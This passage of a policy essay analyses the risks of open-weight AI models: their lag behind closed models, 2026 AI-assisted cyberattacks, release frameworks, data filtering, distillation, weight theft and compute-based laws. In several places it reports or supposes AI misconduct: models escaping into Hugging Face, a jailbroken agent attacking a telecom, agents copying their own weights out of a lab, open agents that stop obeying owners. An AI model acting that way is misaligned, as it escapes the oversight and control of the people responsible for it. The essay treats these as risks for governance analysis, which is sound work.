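Kokotajlo replied in the comments that until the end of 2027 the scenario's open models would not be good enough to make a pandemic virus by themselves, and that few groups want one. Kokotajlo would worry much more if there were evidence of, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the know-how. In 2028 a minor laboratory might release a model equivalent to the frontier model of February 2027, but by then an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably discover terrorists before an attack, and if one happened anyway, they would know how to stop it or limit the damage. Kokotajlo wrote that during an intelligence explosion a year is "so long that it means irrelevance", but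 was not confident about this forecast and thought it depended on how fast AI improves.

The two disagree more about who would be there to stop followers than about what followers could build. Kokotajlo's answer requires controllable superintelligence to arrive before the dangerous open model. The superintelligence's owners would also have to use it to protect everyone else, with a degree of surveillance that Kokotajlo calls unprecedented. That order is plausible on the timetable of *AI 2027*, but if progress is slower, the dangerous open model could come first. The author makes a similar point about the scenario's alternative ending, in which OpenBrain slows down to make its systems safer. Slowing down may reduce the risk of losing control inside the laboratory, but it also delays the superintelligent defender while open models keep improving.

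### What happens when the frontier speeds up

An open model's lag in months and its gap in capability can change separately:

gap in points = lag in months × points the frontier gains per month

In Epoch AI's May comparison, the lag was four months and the gap was 8 points, which implies 2 points per month. If the frontier moved three times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 24 points, the same as the difference on that index between the original GPT-4 (126) and GPT-5 (150). The frontier has averaged less than 2 points per month since late 2024, but the gap would triple whatever the starting pace.

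Suppose a dangerous ability requires a score of 180, and the best closed model scores 174 today and the best open model 166. The threshold is invented, since nobody knows which score corresponds to which danger. The table compares the present pace with two kinds of acceleration.

| | Present pace | Frontier three times as fast, same lag | Frontier three times as fast, open models at present pace |
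|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models reach 180 | After 3 months | After 1 month | After 1 month |
| Open models reach 180 | After 7 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
| Time between the two | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Closed models' score by then | 188 | 204 | 216 |

If the lag stays constant, a faster frontier leaves open models much further behind in capability, but they reach the dangerous level two months earlier. Kokotajlo's view fits the last column better. If the laboratories accelerate because they have AI researchers and compute that others lack, open models reach the threshold no sooner, and defenders get two extra months. When open models do reach it, the leader's 36-point advantage protects people only if the leader uses it on their behalf.

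In cyber skills, the best closed models may already have pulled further ahead of the best open ones, even though the open models' lag in months has shrunk. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, cites a UK government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Meanwhile, the middle of AISI's range for the open models' lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. Together, these figures imply that the best closed models went from about twice as capable as the best open ones to about 2.6 times as capable. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different measurements.

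### If a laboratory hides its lead

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* acknowledges that measured gaps leave out the models laboratories keep private. A laboratory might even keep a whole intelligence explosion secret, because news of rapid self-improvement could make rivals race harder, attract spies, or lead a government to shut the project down or take it over. Once AI systems did most of the research, the laboratory would also have less reason to sell its best model to the public.

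Automation would make the secret easier to keep. One of hundreds of researchers would probably talk, but a few people directing AI agents might not. The company could read everything the agents wrote, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone outside. An employee who did speak out might convince nobody, because people already hear so many exaggerated claims about AI.

A company can't hide a huge data centre, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are serving customers or doing research. If it hid its best product from investors, it would find it harder to raise billions of dollars, although it could keep selling weaker models. Foreign intelligence agencies might also find out. A completely secret intelligence explosion therefore seems fairly unlikely, but a laboratory could plausibly conceal a large part of its lead for some months. This would be harder for Anthropic,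 because METR has a partial view of the company.

Secrecy would make open models look closer to the frontier than they were and leave defenders less time. If a laboratory kept a dangerous capability secret for six months before releasing it, and an open model gained it four months after the release, outsiders would have only four of those ten months to prepare. The open model could be their first warning if the laboratory never released or described its own. Kokotajlo's superintelligent defenders would also be less useful, because a laboratory can't widely deploy a system whose existence it is hiding.

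### What the cyber record of 2026 shows

Open models can now produce serious exploits cheaply. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* summarises polls, conducted with Ipsos in June and September 2026, that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is useful evidence against an immediate wave of attacks on ordinary people, but a poll can easily miss a smaller change. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a similar survey in October with 2,015 respondents. If the cyber polls were about that size and one adult in ten reported an incident, the share would have to rise by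 about two percentage points, or around five million people, to stand out from sampling error.

The polls were also limited to individuals, whereas many attackers target companies, hospitals and governments. They ended too early to reveal much about the strongest open models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back its weights for two weeks, so attackers had it for a few weeks at most before the September poll.

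Reports of attacks involving AI have risen quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. The AI carried out at least part of the attack with some autonomy in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. The database names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases since 2023, which makes it hard to judge how much open models have contributed.

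*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent based on a DeepSeek model with its safeguards bypassed spent two weeks attacking a European telecoms company. But attackers use closed models as well. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that AI lets lone operators run hacking campaigns that once required a state.

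The developer of a closed model can at least intervene against misuse, which nobody can do with a private copy of GLM-5.3. Vicens and Baptista (2026) report in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic broke up a suspected Russia-linked spying campaign against Ukraine and attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons.

The months after the September poll look worse, and a poll that covered them might find a different result. In late October a series of critical software flaws, soon called "Black October", became public. Nathan Lambert had argued against alarm about open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system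 is working, because more people are repairing software. In November Google described an AI framework that had exploited flaws on its own in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). In December *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the theft of more than 50,000 access keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations.

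### The defender's window

The defender's window is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses that most attackers can't yet find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox's technology chief said that a single release had fixed 271 vulnerabilities found this way, and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

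Other projects have struggled to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Aspen Digital reports that by May 22, about six weeks after the model's announcement, Glasswing had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws and told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them. The maintainers had fixed 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. They may have fixed many more since then.

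A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic noted in June that much of the real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average. Organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully deal with flaws that the US government lists as already exploited. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that open models make this delay more dangerous, since attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Defenders who find and fix many flaws during the window therefore have to get each fix to users quickly.

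In September the programmer jyn called this the hard part. Updating power grids and other critical systems may require someone to visit the equipment, or careful staging to avoid an outage. jyn wants companies to hire engineers to check, release and install fixes. jyn also wants companies to divide up their networks and test their backups, to limit the damage from successful attacks. Those precautions remain useful after the window closes, because they don't depend on finding every flaw first.

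In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to act within months to defend against AI cyber threats. Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful offensive AI from malicious actors. More than 100 signatories gave a similar warning in an August letter, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*.

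Open-weight models can catch up with frontier models sooner than people expect. In June, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, predicted that advanced cyber capabilities could reach open-weight models in 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest (2026). Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

On some skills, defenders may have no window before open models catch up with the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When an open model leads, defenders get only as much time as its developer gives them. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access during its two-week delay, but the median time organisations take to deal with a flaw that attackers are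 already exploiting is three times as long.

How much time is enough also depends on the defender. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The article also quotes Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works best for software that one company can update for everybody, and worst for old equipment that each owner has to replace. Defences against biological attacks take several years, so even a year isn't enough to finish them, though it may be enough for governments to recognise the danger and decide how to handle the next release.

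In December 2026, frontier models may have gained an ability that open models don't yet have. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had strengthened against attack. AISI had deliberately built routes for an attacker into its earlier networks, but not into this one. In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its past measurements whether open models would repeat the frontier's recent jumps. If they do, and the lag stays at four to seven months, open models will be able to break into such a network between April and July 2027.

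## Release decisions, safeguards and leaks from closed models

Anyone who runs an automated researcher at home depends on a company that paid to train the model and then released its weights. When Prime Intellect compared models as AI researchers in August 2026, only one open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came near the best closed ones, so the supply of capable open models depended on very few developers. A developer can test a model, delay its release, leave certain knowledge out of its training or keep it private, but only before it releases the weights.

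### Why developers publish weights

Companies often change their minds about openness. Epoch AI attributes this to government strategy, the beliefs of chief executives and business incentives. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several Chinese companies published weights, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models. Alibaba has since leaned towards closed models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and offer open versions "eventually".

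A company that trails the leaders has a reason to give its model away, because wide adoption may be worth more to it than selling a second-best service. That reason weakens as the company catches up, so commercial motives could reduce the supply of strong open models before safety concerns do. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, people could still use and fine-tune K3.1 Pro indefinitely, but they would fall further behind the frontier until another developer released something better.

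### A framework for open releases

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the earlier framework's safeguards assume that the developer can still watch users and withdraw the model. In the new framework's six stages, the developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for unacceptable risk, analyses the model, decides whether and how to release it, reduces the remaining risk, and assigns responsibility for the whole process.

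To set a threshold, the developer considers four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model and who oversees them. Open weights can run anywhere, with no oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, careless ones and the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do with its safeguards gone, after a well-resourced user has fine-tuned it.
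- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish now could therefore become acceptable once defenders have prepared. The framework gives no formula for the threshold, and two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

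Closed developers can tolerate a more capable model because they can filter requests and ban accounts. Open developers lack these controls, so the framework recommends a lower warning level for open models. It also recommends that developers tamper with their own model before release to find out what a determined user could get from it, and test again after any important change in training data, post-training, tools or form of release.

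GLM-5.3 shows why repeated testing matters. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but its cyber skills grew faster than Z.ai expected with more post-training, according to the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained it on cyber tasks, so only the size of the improvement can have been a surprise. Tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed the improvement.

The results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green models get a full release, yellow models get a staged or restricted release, and red models aren't released until the developer has re-evaluated them. Models well below the closed frontier need only light checks. This could be a weakness if the frontier moves quickly, because a capability that needed the strictest checks one year might get only light ones the next. Developers would then have to rely on the red lines, which don't move with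 the frontier, to identify it.

The framework separates ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to those of the model's developer. Most people doing AI research at home would be in the second group. According to the framework, misuse of the largest models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models are expensive to run and fine-tune. But once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the altered version, nobody else has to repeat the work.

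### Leaving out loss of control

The framework omits loss of control from the risks it identifies, on the grounds that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does. It says the risk will be added if such evidence appears. However, it adopts the earlier framework's red lines, which include loss of control. A developer following it would therefore have a limit for this danger but no analysis of how publishing the weights affects it.

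Known incidents partly support the omission. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved closed models, such as the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. But laboratories have the most capable agents and employ people to investigate incidents. Someone whose agent misbehaves on a rented server may never notice and has little reason to report it, so the lack of reports from private users is weak evidence that they don't have such problems.

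The diffusion argument relies more on a mechanism than on past incidents. People who download a model can run it without monitoring, and nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. The framework accepts both points when it discusses misuse and accidents, and it notes that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. These facts seem as relevant to an agent that stops obeying its owner as to a user who attacks a hospital.

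In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues, who include researchers from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, warn that an AI system able to do AI research could keep improving after it leaks. A test on the day of the leak would then understate the eventual danger. The paper is about theft and agents that copy themselves out of a laboratory, but public release could make loss of control worse in the same way, because it gives many more people the same kind of file.

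The warning applies once agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues call this speculative and accept that it may never happen. They count anything below 100 times the compute frontier developers use for training as "little", so an agent could meet the definition and still be unable to improve much on one server.

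How much the omission matters therefore depends on whether small experiments can produce large advances, which is step 4 of the diffusion argument. If they can, an open agent that improves itself on modest hardware is one of the worst risks of open release, but otherwise it is not a serious danger. Nobody can undo a release, so waiting for evidence from released models is a poor policy. A developer could instead run the model without its safeguards on an isolated server before release and measure how far it can improve itself in a few days. Judging by the cost of K3's run in the August study, the chips would cost a few thousand dollars.

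### Thresholds for AI research

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks list capabilities that would require stronger precautions. The three leading closed developers all have the ability to do AI research on their lists.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research | What follows |
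|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress | Strong protection against theft, misuse and sabotage, recommended for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Research ability that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks | Protection of the weights, unless the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |
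| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels of AI self-improvement | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026 | No separate threshold | None specific to AI research |

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if a year of normal progress is equivalent to using nine times as much training compute, a year at double the pace is equivalent to 81 times as much. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is close to this doubling threshold, but it is very uncertain and covers only well-defined tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

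Companies have trouble telling whether they have crossed such a line. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. Anthropic also judged the catastrophic risk from that model automating research to be very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's reasoning did not adequately support this judgment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

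The consequences have also become less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An open developer with no threshold for AI research is a good example of this problem.

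OpenAI is in an awkward position because it is trying to build an automated AI researcher, which its own *Preparedness Framework* treats as a risk. The company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists such a researcher among its main goals. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI had not yet specified them, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

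Google DeepMind has come closest to naming the danger that an individual with an automated AI researcher might pose. Its 2025 framework, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, warned that misuse of models that speed up AI research could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), says that a model's research ability can worsen several other risks. But it lets the company publish the weights of a model that has reached the critical level for AI research if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

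Google and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI research and have published open-weight models, Gemma and gpt-oss, but they keep their best models closed. It is unclear whether any company that publishes the weights of its best model has such a threshold. Z.ai's framework has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, and the red line for loss of control might cover some cases of AI research.

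A single open release with few safeguards may also lead closed developers to relax their own. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a model is safe enough from misuse to deploy. It reasons that if an equally capable model is already available with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop if it finds a problem. Z.ai did this while it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. It gave access first to security partners and then to more users through its service, and it published the weights on August 28. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety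 reasons.

The chance to stop before release is valuable because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

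Two weeks, though, lengthens a four-month lag by only about 12%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai argued that defenders need open tools too, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

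GLM-5.3's licence barely restricts individuals. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue need a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. Everyone else may run it, fine-tune it and use it commercially.

A developer could also let only approved researchers download the weights. This preserves much of the scientific benefit but depends on every recipient keeping them private. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA models in early 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week.

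A staged release would give outsiders time to measure how well the model does AI research, using better agent software than the developer may have tried. But nobody has agreed on what result should stop the release. Without such a threshold, the tests would mostly show what was about to become available.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The most durable safeguard for an open model is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. Before pretraining, the developer uses a program to find and remove documents about, for example, making viruses more harmful. A user who wants the model to have that knowledge must then find the material and train the model on it. Training a model to refuse is less durable because it only discourages the model from using what it already knows.

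Filtering training data has worked well for whole fields of science. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, without performing worse on unrelated tasks. *Open Technical Problems* describes a filter that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

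However, filtering did not work in a test on gpt-oss, and it seems to do little for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it finds in a document or online. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering can make a model worse at attacking computers without also making it worse at defending them, because both require much of the same knowledge.

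In tamper-resistant training, the developer trains the finished model so that its safeguards survive further training. Ideally, removing them would cost about as much as training a new model. Current methods are far from achieving this. The framework cites evidence that "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model, often only hides it, and that a little further training can bring it back. Some evaluations have also overstated the strength of defences.

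Even a safeguard that can be removed could stop many individuals if removing it takes enough compute. If it took 1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run, a rented eight-chip server would need about ten years. But a state or a large company could do it in days, and if it published the modified model, others wouldn't have to remove the safeguard themselves. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the best-equipped user who is willing to publish the result. *Open Technical Problems* warns that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard.

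Removing safeguards used to take time and deep knowledge, but it became much more accessible and popular during 2026, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Automated research may speed this up, because restoring a missing skill is much like the work agents already do in PostTrainBench.

### Why research skill is different

These methods suit knowledge that few legitimate users need. Most programmers never ask how to modify a virus, so a developer can remove that information and still sell a good coding model. But AI research involves writing code, fixing bugs, reading results and reasoning about what to try next, and a model without those abilities would lack most of what the developer's customers want.

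A developer could filter machine-learning papers out of a model's training data and keep the rest of computer science. The model would know less about optimizers and datasets, but whoever runs it could give it the papers to read, since most are public. The better the model is at reading and coding, the less the filtering would achieve. Filtering would also make the model worse for the many people who use AI to build ordinary machine-learning software.

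Training the model to refuse AI research is no more promising, because most such research is harmless and users can train the refusals away.

The framework mentions that it might eventually help to train some abilities into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the public version. Researchers have shown this only in small models. Isolating research skill would also be much harder than isolating knowledge of viruses, because planning an experiment uses the same reasoning as planning any other long task.

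Developers can therefore make an open research agent less useful for a few dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons, but they have no proven way to publish a strong coding model that is bad at AI research. If a company thinks an open model that can do AI research is too dangerous, its only reliable option is to keep the weights private.

### Distillation

Closed models can still help open ones improve. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights and can collect the answers through an ordinary paid service.

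In a well-known example of distillation, DeepSeek-R1, which is far too large for a gaming card, was the teacher for several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger student's weights need 16 GB, half the memory of an RTX 5090. Distillation helps with step 2 of the diffusion argument because it moves some of a large model's ability into one that a person can run at home.

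The benefit of distillation varies a lot by subject. Without it, a developer would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match the students' scores on a test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that, averaged over many skills, distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, a family of open models, is one of the best examples. It beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used.

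Student models tend to do worse outside the skills they were trained on, and very small ones can't store all of the teacher's knowledge. Training a model to reason through long tasks usually requires trial and error as well as examples. Distillation is best for catching up, since a student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it.

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, although about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. At K3.1 Pro's price, 4 billion output tokens would cost $40,000, which is too much for most individuals but trivial for a company. A person who wants to improve one narrow skill needs far fewer examples and can often download a set someone else has made.

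Distillation is hard to stop because a distiller's requests can look like any other customer's. AISI's simulated attacks could each use up to 100 million tokens, so 40 of them could use as many as it took to distil R1, though agents read many more tokens than they write. A distiller could also spread requests over many accounts. A laboratory can limit copying more reliably by selling its best models only to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. Fewer people can then copy the model, but the laboratory loses revenue.

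### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that distillation would miss. Clymer and colleagues warn that the thief could use it to build more powerful systems without a large team of human researchers. That advantage is greatest for a state or a company with plenty of chips. Individuals would gain only if the thief published the weights, and they would still have to rent a powerful server to run a model as large as K3.

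Anthropic has described many of its planned defences. Employees need a hardware key and approval from other people to reach the weights, and their access is temporary. The company also planned to store fake weights to expose intruders. Because the weights are large files, a laboratory can also slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A model of K3's size, about 1.56 TB, would take three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but almost five months at one megabit per second.

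These defences have gaps. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard at the time, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. For models that can automate AI research, its current policy recommends much stronger protection across the industry, roughly the fourth of the five levels that the think tank RAND uses for securing model weights. This should make theft difficult even for well-funded attackers, including states, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level unilaterally.

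The thief could also be an AI agent inside the laboratory that copies its own weights to an outside machine. Clymer and colleagues want laboratories to have security strong enough to prevent this before agents can rapidly improve themselves. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow such an agent as much as a human thief, but only if the agent could not change them. That is harder to guarantee when agents write most of a laboratory's code, including the software that protects the weights.

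## Laws, chip controls and what they would catch

Governments can try to control open-weight models and automated research with laws and limits on the supply of computing power. Most existing rules apply to large training runs, large amounts of computing or large companies, and automated research at home involves none of these. To see what each rule would catch, this section applies it to three machines: one gaming card at home, an eight-chip server rented for a week, and a cluster able to train a frontier model.

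### How far an individual is from the thresholds

Eight H200s, each running at 40% of a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, give the earlier figure for a week (604,800 seconds):

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

An RTX 5090 gaming card is about a fifth as fast as an H200 at this kind of work, so it performs about 5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week. The assumed frontier cluster has 32,000 H200s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

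The table shows how long each machine would have to run to reach the thresholds in existing and proposed rules. The draft treaty comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

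| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | Gaming card | Eight H200s | 32,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: monitoring | 4 years | 36 days | 13 minutes |
| 10^23 | EU: general-purpose model | 40 years | 1 year | 2 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban | 400 years | 10 years | 22 hours |
| 10^25 | EU: systemic risk | 4,000 years | 100 years | 9 days |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 40,000 years | 1,000 years | 90 days |

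A week on the rented server uses about 5,000 times less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 50,000 times less than the threshold in California and New York. It is also below the strictest threshold in the draft treaty. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, which makes little difference to gaps this large. An individual would run out of money before reaching the EU threshold, because 10^25 FLOP would cost about $30 million at $4.29 an hour per chip.

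### Laws based on training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork, such as technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

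The strongest open-weight models are probably too large for the exemption. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Its much smaller predecessor, Kimi K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion. A Chinese company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties as an American one. If the company ignored them, the EU could fine it or restrict the model, but neither would remove copies that people already had.

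People who modify a model rarely become responsible for it under the Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the rented server would need about 33 years to do that much computation. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research.

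California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold. Neither law exempts open-weight models, but both mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices, so a company can comply and still publish its weights. METR's *Notes* describe a guide for laboratory staff that covers these laws, the EU's code of practice and a similar law in Illinois.

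These laws would cover the frontier cluster but not the other two machines. That is largely deliberate, since a high threshold spares universities, small companies and hobbyists.

A compute threshold can miss automated research because it applies to one model's training, whereas automated research consists of many small experiments. Kimi K3's 3.6-day run in Prime Intellect's August study used at most about 10^21 FLOP across all its experiments. The models in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 250,000 times less than the EU threshold. A threshold low enough to cover those models would also cover a gaming card running for six days.

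Lawmakers therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a better compute threshold. If small experiments rarely improve large models, the high thresholds exclude little that matters. But if a small experiment can produce an advance as important as the transformer, the laws would apply only when a large developer trained a model with the new method. Governments would still have some control over the frontier, because most inventors would need someone else's cluster to make full use of their idea. Governments would lose that control if the method needed so little compute that the inventor could use it alone, as Byrnes expects.

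### Rented chips and the supply of open models

US export controls aim mainly to keep advanced computing from China and a few other countries. The restrictions on buying chips depend on where a company is headquartered. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), under guidance from May 2026 a licence requirement also applies to a company whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary, but it could still rent someone else's chips.

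A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in the restricted countries.

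The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. One H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. A server with eight H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, reaches 1% of the threshold. The frontier cluster has more than 40 times the threshold TPP, but the rule applies only if the cluster serves a company from a restricted country.

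A company just below the threshold would still have much more computing power than an individual. With 750 H100s, it could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months and reach 10^25 FLOP in slightly more than a year. It couldn't easily get around the limit by splitting the work between connected data centres, because the rule counts sites that share resources as one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires operators to find out who directly and indirectly owns their customers. The licence requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

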